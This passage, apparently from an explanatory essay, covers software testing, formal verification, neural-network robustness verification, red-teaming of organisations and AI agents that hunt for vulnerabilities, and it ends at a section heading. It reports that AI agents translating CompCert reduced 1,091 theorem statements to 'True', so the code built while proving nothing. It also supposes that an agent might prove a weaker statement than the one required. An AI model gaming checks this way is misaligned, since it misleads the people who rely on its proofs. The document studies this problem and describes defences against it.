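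In three hours of fuzzing each, the accepted targets covered 18.7% more edges on average than the originals. Together they produced 1,528 distinct crashes, compared with two from the ten original targets, but this comparison favours the new targets because there were over 600 times as many of them. Of the 1,528 crashes, 1,466 were failed assertions and 62 were memory errors. A failed assertion indicates a bug only if the relation it checks is true, and Qian and colleagues did not establish how many of the crashes were bugs.

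In one case, a model proposed that adding spaces and blank lines to the end of a file in YAML, a format for configuration data, should not change how a library reads it, and two researchers accepted this relation. The resulting target crashed 141 times, always at the same assertion, but the library was working correctly, because whitespace at the end of some YAML files belongs to a block of text and changes its content. The researchers gave ChatGPT an explanation and an example, and it rewrote the target to exclude such files. The new version crashed 162 times on other inputs, and the researchers concluded that false alarms remained.

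The study therefore suggests that language models can easily produce plausible relations. It gives much less reason to trust a violation as a sign of failure before someone has checked the relation against the documentation.

### When only the purpose is violated

In a list of bug types and tools for detecting them, Payer recommends one sanitizer each for memory, concurrency and type errors, but writes "Good luck!" for logic bugs. The refund overpayment is one of the easier logic bugs to detect, because the program broke one of the shop's written rules. Logic bugs are harder to detect when the program follows every written rule.

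Suppose the shop gives ten loyalty points with every order, and nobody has considered what happens to the points after a refund. A customer can place an order, collect the points, take a full refund and start again. The program doesn't crash, and r never exceeds p. A second implementation of the same rules would award the same points, and splitting the refund would gain the customer nothing. The program does what its programmer intended, but the customer collects points for refunded orders.

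A fuzzer may well generate this sequence, since it needs only an order and a refund, but every oracle described so far would accept it. Someone has to recognise that the sequence defeats the purpose of the points. People know about expectations and norms that nobody has written down, so Barr and colleagues treat a person as the final source of information about correctness when automatic oracles fall short.

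Once the shop decides that a fully refunded order should earn no points, a tester can write this rule as an assertion and let a fuzzer search for cases that violate it. The rule doesn't cover a customer who returns 60 of an order of 100. One manager may want to take back all ten points, another six, and a third none. Until the shop chooses, a tester cannot say whether a program that takes back six is correct.

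## How formal verification works

Once the shop has decided exactly what its refund program must do, an engineer can try to show that no sequence of actions breaks the rule. Model checking, described earlier, does this by searching all of a model's states. In a deductive proof, the engineer instead shows that a condition is true at the start and that every possible step keeps it true. This doesn't require checking the states one by one, so it also works when there are infinitely many.

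### Exploring every reachable state

Clarke recalls in *Model Checking* that he and his students Emerson and Sistla proposed the method in the early 1980s for concurrent systems, in which several processes run at once. Sifakis and Queille independently developed a similar technique in Grenoble at about the same time.

A basic model checker keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored, starting with the initial states. It repeatedly takes a state from the list, works out every state one step away, and adds the new ones. For each new state, it checks the property and records which state it came from. If a state violates the property, the checker follows these records back to an initial state and returns the route as a counterexample. If the list runs out, every reachable state satisfies the property.

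On an order of 100, the faulty refund program can reach 101 new states in one step. In 100 of these the shop has refunded a sum from 1 to 100, and in the other a day has passed. All of them satisfy r ≤ p. In two steps the program can refund 1 and then 100, which takes r to 101, and the checker stops there. The checker explores every state one step away before any state two steps away, so no counterexample can be shorter than the one it returns.

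Some requirements concern whole sequences of states, for example that the shop eventually answers every refund request. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A counterexample to the refund requirement is a path into a loop that the program can repeat forever without answering a pending request.

### Proving an invariant

An invariant is a condition that holds in the starting state and that every transition preserves. Every reachable state is some number of transitions from the start, so an invariant holds in every reachable state. For the refund program, the engineer wants to prove that the refunded sum r lies between 0 and the price p, or 0 ≤ r ≤ p.

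At the start r is 0, so the condition holds as long as the price isn't negative. When a day passes, r and p stay the same, so the condition still holds. The remaining case is a refund of x. The engineer may assume that 0 ≤ r ≤ p held before the refund and that the program checked d ≤ 30 and x ≤ p, and must show that 0 ≤ r + x ≤ p holds afterwards.

This step fails because r ≤ p and x ≤ p imply only that r + x ≤ 2p. With p = 100, r = 60 and x = 60, the sum is 120. The lower bound also fails because the check doesn't require x to be positive, so a request for −50 would take r from 0 to −50. The random tests described earlier would never have found this lower-bound failure, since they only drew amounts from 1 to 100.

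The written rule has the same gap. Suppose the card company ignores a refund of −50 but the program records it. The customer can then request a refund of 150 on an order of 100, and the request meets the rule's condition because −50 + 150 = 100.

The corrected program checks that d ≤ 30, x > 0 and r + x ≤ p. Since r was at least 0 and x > 0, r + x is greater than 0, and the program has already checked that r + x ≤ p. This completes the proof, which covers every price, every amount and any number of requests, whereas the model checker's run covered only an order of 100 with whole amounts.

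A proof step can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose another version stores the remaining balance b, which starts at p. It approves a positive refund of x if x ≤ b, then adds x to r and subtracts it from b. This version never overpays, but the same proof fails. The assumption r ≤ p allows a state that the program can never reach, with p = 100, r = 60 and b = 100, from which a refund of 60 would overpay. The engineer has to prove a stronger invariant that also includes b = p − r. Then r + x ≤ r + b = p, and the proof succeeds.

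Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a deductive proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified programming tasks, divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. In the languages Dafny and Verus, programmers write much of the proof as "ghost" instructions, which have no effect when the program runs. They can state a loop's invariant, for example, and leave a constraint solver to check that each iteration preserves it. In Lean, they build the proof themselves with commands called tactics.

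### When there are too many states

Model checkers explore a system's states automatically, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables or processes. A system with 30 yes/no variables has 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion. Ten processes with ten local states each have 10^10 combinations, or ten billion. According to Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001), this growth, called the state explosion problem, generally limited the first model checkers to designs with fewer than a million states, which for hardware meant circuits with around twenty latches (a latch stores one bit).

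Sometimes an engineer can avoid the problem by dividing the system. One refund order of 100 has 3,232 states, so ten such orders have about 10^35 states together. But a refund on one order does not affect the others, so the engineer only needs to check one. Processes that share data or wait for each other are harder to separate.

Around 1990, researchers began to represent whole sets of states symbolically. For instance, the formula r ≤ 100 stands for 101 refund totals at once. Their tools stored such sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which test the variables in a fixed order and store identical parts only once. With 30 variables, about 537 million states have an even number of variables set to "yes". A BDD for this set needs only 59 decision nodes, each testing one variable, because after each variable it only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. The subtitle of *Symbolic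 model checking* (Clarke, Hwang and colleagues, 1992) gives the scale they had reached as "10^20 states and beyond".

With this method, the size of the binary decision diagram (BDD) matters more than the number of states. Some systems have no small BDD. For multiplier circuits, like the one in Dijkstra's example, the BDD grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Another remedy, bounded model checking, is to search only up to a fixed number of steps. Veith (2012), in *Model Checking*, dates it to work by Biere, Clarke and Zhu in 1998. The tool builds one large formula and gives it to a constraint solver. A solution is a sequence of states that begins with an initial state, where each state leads to the next and the last violates the property. For the faulty refund program, the formula first has a solution at two steps.

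If the solver finds no failure within 20 steps, the program may still fail at step 21. The result is a proof only if the bound is large enough to cover every reachable state. For the corrected program and an order of 100, 32 steps are enough, because reaching any refunded total takes at most one refund and reaching any age takes at most 31 day changes. The model treats all ages above 30 as the same. For most real systems, nobody knows how many steps are enough.

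Abstraction makes the model itself smaller by merging states into groups. The abstract model has a step from one group to another if any state in the first group has a step to any state in the second. It can therefore do everything the original model can, and usually some things the original cannot, which engineers call over-approximation. This keeps the verifier sound, meaning that it never reports an unsafe model as safe, but it can produce false alarms about failures that are possible only in the abstract model.

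Suppose a tool groups the states of the stored-balance program only by whether r ≤ p. The group that satisfies r ≤ p includes the unreachable state with r = 60 and b = 100, so the abstract model allows an overpayment. The tool replays this counterexample on the detailed model and finds that it can't happen there. It then adds the fact b = p − r to the grouping, and the false alarm disappears when it checks again. Veith and four other researchers published this loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in 2000. Model checkers for ordinary software, such as SLAM and BLAST, followed.

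### What Rice's theorem rules out

No method can fully automate verification for all programs, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

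No tool can decide for every program whether it overpays a refund. Given any program Q that makes no payments, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then refunds 120 on an order of 100. The new program overpays if and only if Q eventually stops. A tool that could decide for every program whether it overpays could therefore decide for every program whether it stops, and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

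The theorem does not prevent an engineer from proving a particular program correct, as the refund proof shows. It also allows tools that sometimes fail to reach an answer or raise false alarms, and tools that accept only programs in a restricted language. If a model has finitely many states, exhaustive search always finishes in principle. Real computers technically have finitely many states because their memory is finite, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

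### The seL4 kernel

The best-known large proof about a working program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, the original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in processor instructions. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line verified.

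People wrote these lines by hand, and Isabelle checked them. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The whole project took about 25 person-years. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into tools and proof libraries.

In 2009 the group proved functional correctness, which means the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel allows. For the shop, this would be like proving that the refund program never does anything the table of rules forbids. Functional correctness also rules out many ordinary bugs, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. The seL4 project later proved that the specification implies security properties, including one about keeping secrets. It also extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so users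 there no longer have to trust the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs assume that the assembly code (about 340 lines on ARM processors) and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Another assumption is that no device other than the processor and its memory-management unit writes directly to memory, unless someone has verified the software that controls the device. The proof about secrets covers only the channels in the model, which do not include what an attacker can learn from how long an operation takes.

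The gap is less obvious for virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. The developers assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and they prove conditions on the kernel to justify this assumption. But Isabelle can't check whether they have listed all the necessary conditions, so they acknowledge that human error is possible. They consider errors in assumptions like these much more likely than errors in the proof.

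Reviewers can at least focus on these assumptions instead of checking all the code. The labor is harder to avoid. The team spent 25 person-years verifying 7,500 lines, or about 300 lines per person-year, although later projects could reuse its tools.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Language models have started to reduce the effort of writing proofs. They suit this task because a proof assistant rejects any invalid step, so an unreliable model can still produce a valid proof. The metamorphic relations that language models wrote for OSS-Fuzz had no such check.

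Progress was fast in 2025 and 2026. On VERINA, a set of 189 small verified-programming tasks in Lean, the best system in the original 2025 study proved 4.9% at the first attempt. Later that year, the company Harmonic reported resolving 183 of the tasks. It proved 160 statements and refuted the other 23, so at least 23 of the benchmark's statements were false. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 conditions taken from industrial verification, the best specialised prover in the original study, from early 2026, proved 3% in eight attempts.

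In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) then resolved all 189 VERINA tasks and 597 of the 600 NTP4VC conditions, 588 of them by proof. Their system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. A main agent divides a proof into parts, hands them to other agents and tests many proof steps in parallel. EasyProver also proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam university mathematics competition and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training. That would make the scores less impressive, but the proofs would still be valid.

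The system did less well on new tasks. Ganguly and colleagues had AI agents solve programming exercises in Rust, translated the solutions into Lean and generated statements about them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 1,054 (52.7%) within 30 minutes each. The rate fell from 66.7% for programs that solved easy exercises to 37.6% for hard ones. The proofs had to cover details such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them, which a mathematical description of the same algorithm can leave out. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so 52.7% could understate the system's ability.

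Large existing proofs bring their own difficulties. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but could not correctly apply a tactic designed for such proofs. A later project had more success with CompCert, the verified C compiler. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one expert directed AI agents to move the compiler's verified core, about 149,000 lines in the original source, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs in about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction.

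Before the agents began most of the proofs, however, a review found 1,091 theorems whose statements the translation had reduced to "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, but such a proof proves nothing about the compiler. The translated code had built successfully despite these errors, and the expert's team found them only because other agents compared the translation with the original.

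If an AI agent could choose which statement to prove about the refund program, it might likewise prove only that no single refund exceeds the price, which is also true of the faulty version. EasyProver prevents this by setting the statement before the proof begins. It also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or unapproved axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement is the one the shop needs.

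### Bounds through a neural network

A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, that nobody chose by hand. It has no readable rules that an engineer could use to prove it correct. Its calculations are still exact, and a verifier can follow them for a whole range of inputs at once.

The property usually verified is local robustness. The verifier takes one picture and lets every pixel value change by up to a small amount ε. It tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture in this range. The network computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so the verifier has to show that the right label's score stays above all the others.

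Most networks in this field consist of units that add up weighted inputs and apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2a − 3b + 0.4), where a and b can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The sum is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, which gives 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.4 = −0.6. It is highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, which gives 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.4. After ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.4. A verifier can use this interval as an input to the next layer and repeat the calculation, layer by layer, to the end of the network.

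The intervals always contain the true outputs, so the method is sound, but they are often wider than necessary. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two units compute u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. The sum never exceeds 1, because at least one of the outputs is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats u and v as if they could vary independently. It therefore cannot prove that u + v ≤ 1.5, even though this is true. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

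Given enough time, a complete verifier can always settle the question by splitting the problem into cases for each unit whose input could be positive or negative. If x ≥ 0, then v is 0 and u is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then u is 0 and v is at most 1. In both cases u + v is at most 1, which proves the property. With 30 such units there could be about 1.07 billion cases, as many as for 30 yes/no variables, so verifiers stop splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

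Tighter bounds reduce branching, so the leading tools replace plain intervals with bounds that are linear functions of the input. For x between −1 and 1, u is at most (1 + x)/2 and v is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, x cancels out, leaving u + v ≤ 1 without any branching.

### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, researchers can use randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. It creates a new classifier that makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of copies that get each label by much.

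Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the top label to noisy copies with a probability of at least q, where q is above one half. Then the label stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(q). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For q = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed distance is about 0.32.

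Nobody can calculate the probability exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples. If 940 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 0.9. The formula is a theorem, but the tester applies it to an estimate, so the guarantee has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on an unlucky sample. The guarantee applies only to the new classifier, not to the original network, and heavy noise makes the new classifier less accurate.

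### What current verifiers can handle

The main comparison of neural-network verifiers is a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, decided 3,108.

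The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
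| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers were almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the winner left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided. Transformers contain several kinds of non-linear calculation that are harder to bound than ReLU. Some of the VGG-16 problems also allowed only one pixel to change. The organisers of the transformer set had removed pictures that a simple method could verify, so these results do not show what share of all pictures a verifier could handle.

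Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence of ACT's ability, because the organisers had also removed most pictures for which an attack succeeded, so a tool that always answered "safe" would have got a similar score. Verifiers do have bugs, and Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. In the long term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Isabelle already do.

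Finding counterexamples is easier than proving that none exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, first searches for a counterexample by changing the picture in the direction that most lowers the score for the right answer, then attempts a proof using straight-line bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

Even a correct verifier proves something only about a model of the network. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. Rounding can change the network's answer for inputs near the boundary between two labels. The organisers therefore ran each claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdict repeatable, though another computer might still give a different result.

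Training can also make networks easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. One network in the competition gave the right label to 83.54% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A verifier could prove that 66.04% of them would keep the right label even if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. For another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%.

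These proofs cover every picture in the permitted range, which testing could never do. But the range includes only small numerical changes to the original picture. A photograph of the same road sign in rain, or from a different angle, usually falls far outside it. The proof also assumes the original label is correct, because nobody has a formula for what makes a picture show a stop sign. The aircraft networks are an exception. They have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state requirements about whole regions of the sky.

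One set of problems in the competition applies the method to sentences. The organisers reworded each sentence in several ways that should keep its meaning, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing these lists. The verifiers had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this in 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A new wording of the same sentence may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

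## Red-teaming of organisations by people

The shop could prove its refund program correct and still lose money if an employee bypassed the program and paid a persuasive caller by bank transfer. In a red-team exercise, a group acts as the adversary of a plan, an organisation or a system and looks for weaknesses like this one. The group chooses its own methods within agreed limits, which distinguishes red-teaming from several related exercises.

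| Exercise | What happens | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspectors compare practice with a list of requirements | They check 50 past refunds for a receipt and a signature |
| Penetration test | Testers try to break into specified technical systems | They try to log in to the order database from outside |
| War game | Two sides play against each other and an umpire decides the results | One group plays dishonest customers, another plays the help desk |
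| Stress test | Analysts calculate how a model of the organisation would fare in fixed scenarios | They work out how much cash is left if customers return a fifth of December's orders |
| Red-team exercise | A group attacks as an adversary would, by routes it chooses | It tries to get back more than it paid |

Real exercises often mix these types. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) calls its airport tests "covert penetration testing audits", although they consist of carrying forbidden objects past security staff.

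### How an exercise runs

Suppose the shop hires a team to test its staff refund policy. The team and the owner first agree on a threat model, which here is a customer who wants money, has read the policy and is willing to lie, but has no accomplice on the staff. They then set the scope, which is what the team may attack. In this test, the team may attack the help desk and two branches, using 20 orders the owner has created for the purpose. The rules of engagement govern how the team may attack. Its members may invent stories but may not threaten or bribe anyone, and each carries a manager's phone number in case an employee calls the police.

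Only the owner and that manager know about the exercise, because employees who knew would probably follow the policy more carefully than usual. The team also needs an oracle, so it agrees beforehand that an attack succeeds if the shop pays out more on an order than the customer paid.

On the third day, a tester returns an order of 100 at a branch and gets a cash refund. The branch writes these refunds in a book and enters them into the computer after closing. That afternoon the tester phones the help desk, where an employee sees r = 0 on the screen and refunds another 100 to the card. Both employees have followed the policy. A fuzzer or model checker run on the refund program would never find this failure, because paying cash at a branch is not one of the program's actions.

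The exercise ends when the team has used all 20 orders or three weeks have passed, but stops immediately if it affects a real customer. The report lists the steps in order so that someone else can repeat them, and records whether an employee broke the policy or the policy allowed the payment. More training might help in the first case but wouldn't in the second. The owner then tells the branches to enter cash refunds immediately, and the team tries again, perhaps by asking what a branch does when its connection is down.

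### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about a red team concerns a war game that the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002 to test new ideas about fighting. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Some moved real aircraft and ships, while others fought in a computer simulation set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people played the United States. A red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile force in the Gulf. A control group acted as umpire.

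Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper decided to strike first, with missiles launched from the ground, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that it took five or ten minutes.

Red also avoided the communications that Blue expected to intercept. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper (2002) describes sending sensitive messages by courier and using flashing lights to clear aircraft for take-off. Control staff had used a computer model to predict how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. They assumed that Red would switch to mobile phones and satellites once certain links were gone. Trying every combination of destroyed links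 in that model would not have revealed the couriers, although Van Riper says that Blue's own database described Red's methods.

The umpire for the sea battle, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, assessed the hits and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. In the simulation, however, the control group counted four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper reports that the group based its count on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF was Blue's joint task force).

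From the start, the rules for night operations barred Red from launching major attacks except in response to Blue. The control group's reported reason was a shortage of Blue support staff and simulation operators for round-the-clock play. The rules changed on 28 July and again on 29 July. Under the last version, for fighting on land, "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." Van Riper thought these changes did little damage. He objected much more strongly when the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's forces on 29 July. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and controllers planned to turn off any that survived.

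By August, the control group was scripting individual results. Blue calculated that it could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so the control group told Red to surrender two of them. Blue could not find Red's commander either. From 5 August, controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended these decisions in a press briefing (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the landings had to go ahead on time. In a real war, Blue would have waited for Red's chemical weapons to disperse or landed elsewhere.

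Kernan also gave reasons to distrust the sinking. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulated fleet was moved to match, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's report addresses only some of these objections. When the naval expert removed every hit from an air-launched missile, which the simulated defences could not stop, Blue lost just one ship fewer. This did not show how the fleet would have fared farther out at sea.

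The attack is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a real fleet, and Blue's eventual victory is even weaker evidence that its methods worked. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but according to Zenko, Joint Forces Command admitted in its own final report that "the end state was scripted". Players in a war game can record a defeat, refloat the ships and learn from the next round, as Blue did when it fended off Red's later attacks. But once the control group took over Red's decisions, nobody could learn how Blue would do against an enemy who adapted.

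An older example had worse consequences. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), Japanese officers lost several carriers in a war game rehearsing the Battle of Midway, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

### Covert tests at airports

An umpire has much less to decide when testers carry a fake bomb through a checkpoint. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) sent undercover testers through passenger checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Washington Times (2015) reported tests at eight of the 450 US airports where the TSA conducts or oversees screening (DHS OIG, 2015).

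The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the tests examined the whole system under real conditions, in testimony quoted by the blog emptywheel. The tests found failures of equipment, procedures and people, and "layers of security simply missing". In one incident, which BGR relates from an ABC News report, a tester with a fake explosive taped to his back set off the metal detector, but the officer who then searched him found nothing. A test of the detector alone would have missed this failure, because the detector worked.

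ABC News also reported that 67 of 70 attempts succeeded, or about 96%. The inspector general has not confirmed this figure, because the detailed results are secret. Even if it is right, it measures only how often these testers got through with these objects. Real smugglers might be less skilled, or might have help from an airport employee.

The tests had immediate effects. Roth told the Senate that the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, and the agency's acting head soon lost the post. It is less clear whether the tests led to lasting improvement. The DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found weaknesses in both screeners and equipment, but the office published no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the TSA had improved in two years. For checked baggage, Roth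 (2015) reported that a 2014 audit found no improvement since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million in between.

### Bank stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had invested much of that money in bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that costs 100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 once similar new bonds pay 4%. A bank can wait for the bond to mature and get its 100 back, unless its depositors want their money before then.

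The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year by calculating their losses in a hypothetical crisis. According to a Bloomberg article in CU Times (2023), the Fed's crisis scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term rates. The exceptions were in 2013 and 2015, when one scenario raised short-term Treasury yields to 2.5% within a year. The 2015 version added nearly three more percentage points over the following two years, and all 31 banks passed. The severe scenario for 2022 had rates falling even further than the one for 2021, according to Banking Exchange. The three-month yield instead rose from 0.4% in March 2022 to nearly 5% a year later.

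SVB did not take the 2022 test. In its review of the rules that applied to the bank, the Federal Reserve says that SVB's first official stress test would have been in 2024. Without a 2018 law and the rules that followed it, SVB would have been tested every year from 2020. Earlier testing alone would probably not have exposed the danger from rising rates, because the scenarios from 2020 to 2022 did not include it. The older rules would also have required SVB to run its own tests, with scenarios built around its particular weaknesses. This is closer to red-teaming, although a bank that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy.

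SVB's internal tests support that worry. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that the bank's board set an interest-rate limit based only on a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. Another internal measure showed losses if rates rose. In April 2022, managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing what the bank owned.

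They did something similar with cash. At the end of August 2022, the bank's own test showed that it would be about $18 billion short after 30 days of stress. In October, managers changed two assumptions. One change cut the amount required by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The reviewers could not establish why managers made the changes, but wrote that changing assumptions was not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to examine them in 2023.

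Whether a bank passed could also depend on the choice of test. In February 2023, SVB had 102.5% of the liquid assets required by a lighter version of a standard 30-day test, but only 82.6% of those required by the full version. SVB was not subject to either version at the time, and the run that destroyed it took two days.

A red team would instead have started by asking how to make this particular bank fail. It might have combined rising interest rates with a few large groups of depositors who talk to each other and hold more than the insured limit. This is easy to say in hindsight, and a better scenario might not have saved the bank. Supervisors had already criticised the bank's deposit assumptions in November 2021. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers first, but also its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve's 2023 tests already included a market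 shock closer to current conditions, although CU Times reported that banks would face no penalty for doing badly. JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus* reports that the Federal Reserve announced several exploratory scenarios for future tests after that year's bank failures.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against a proposal regardless of their own view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this technique with real disagreement in small discussion groups. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate.

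The result supports recruiting people who doubt the plan. Kernan did this when he chose Van Riper, a known sceptic of the ideas under test, and said he wanted him because he was controversial. But the experiment measured how discussion affects a group's thinking, so it has less bearing on a covert test of airport security, where the tester's opinion of the security doesn't affect whether a fake bomb gets through.

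### Objections and replies

Red-teaming depends heavily on skill, so when a team finds nothing, the sponsor cannot easily tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. Military practitioners have therefore tried to make the work more professional. Kernan called for expert opposing forces in future experiments, and Zenko reports that Blue's commander, General Bell, later set up at least 20 red teams. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), one of whom served on Van Riper's team, say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers of red-teaming use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a war game. Training can raise the general standard, but it does not show a sponsor how good a particular team is.

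Sponsors can also restrict a team or ignore its findings. Kernan replied that every exercise has limits, especially with real troops, and that he would rather test new ideas in simulation, where controllers can stop, go back and try again. Simulation would remove the pressure of a 36-hour window, but the organisation would still be under pressure to prove that its own ideas work. An independent tester helps with this second pressure. The DHS OIG is outside the TSA and reports to Congress, so the TSA cannot rewrite its results. The TSA can still reject its advice, and it rejected most of the 17 recommendations from an inspection of its faster screening lanes, according to Roth (2015).

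A red team cannot show that it has tried every route. A fuzzer can measure what share of a program's control-flow edges it has reached, but nobody has a list of all the ways to carry an object past a checkpoint or trick a shop's staff into handing over money. A red team can record which routes it tried and what it assumed, so that the next team can try different ones. If separate teams keep finding the same few routes, there may be few easy ones left to find, or the teams may have learned the same tricks.

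## Language models that search code for vulnerabilities

A good red team studies its target before attacking, and language models can now study source code in the same way. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file reader and a command line. The model outputs a command for a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. To look for a vulnerability, an agent reads code, forms a hypothesis about a fault and tests it by running the program.

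In the refund program, an agent might notice that the code never checks the running total, then write and run a test with two refunds of 60 to confirm the overpayment. A fuzzer runs inputs first, and a person looks for the fault afterwards. The agent may need only one run, but because it tests only for suspected faults, it may miss unexpected ones that random inputs can trigger.

### Mandiant's pipeline

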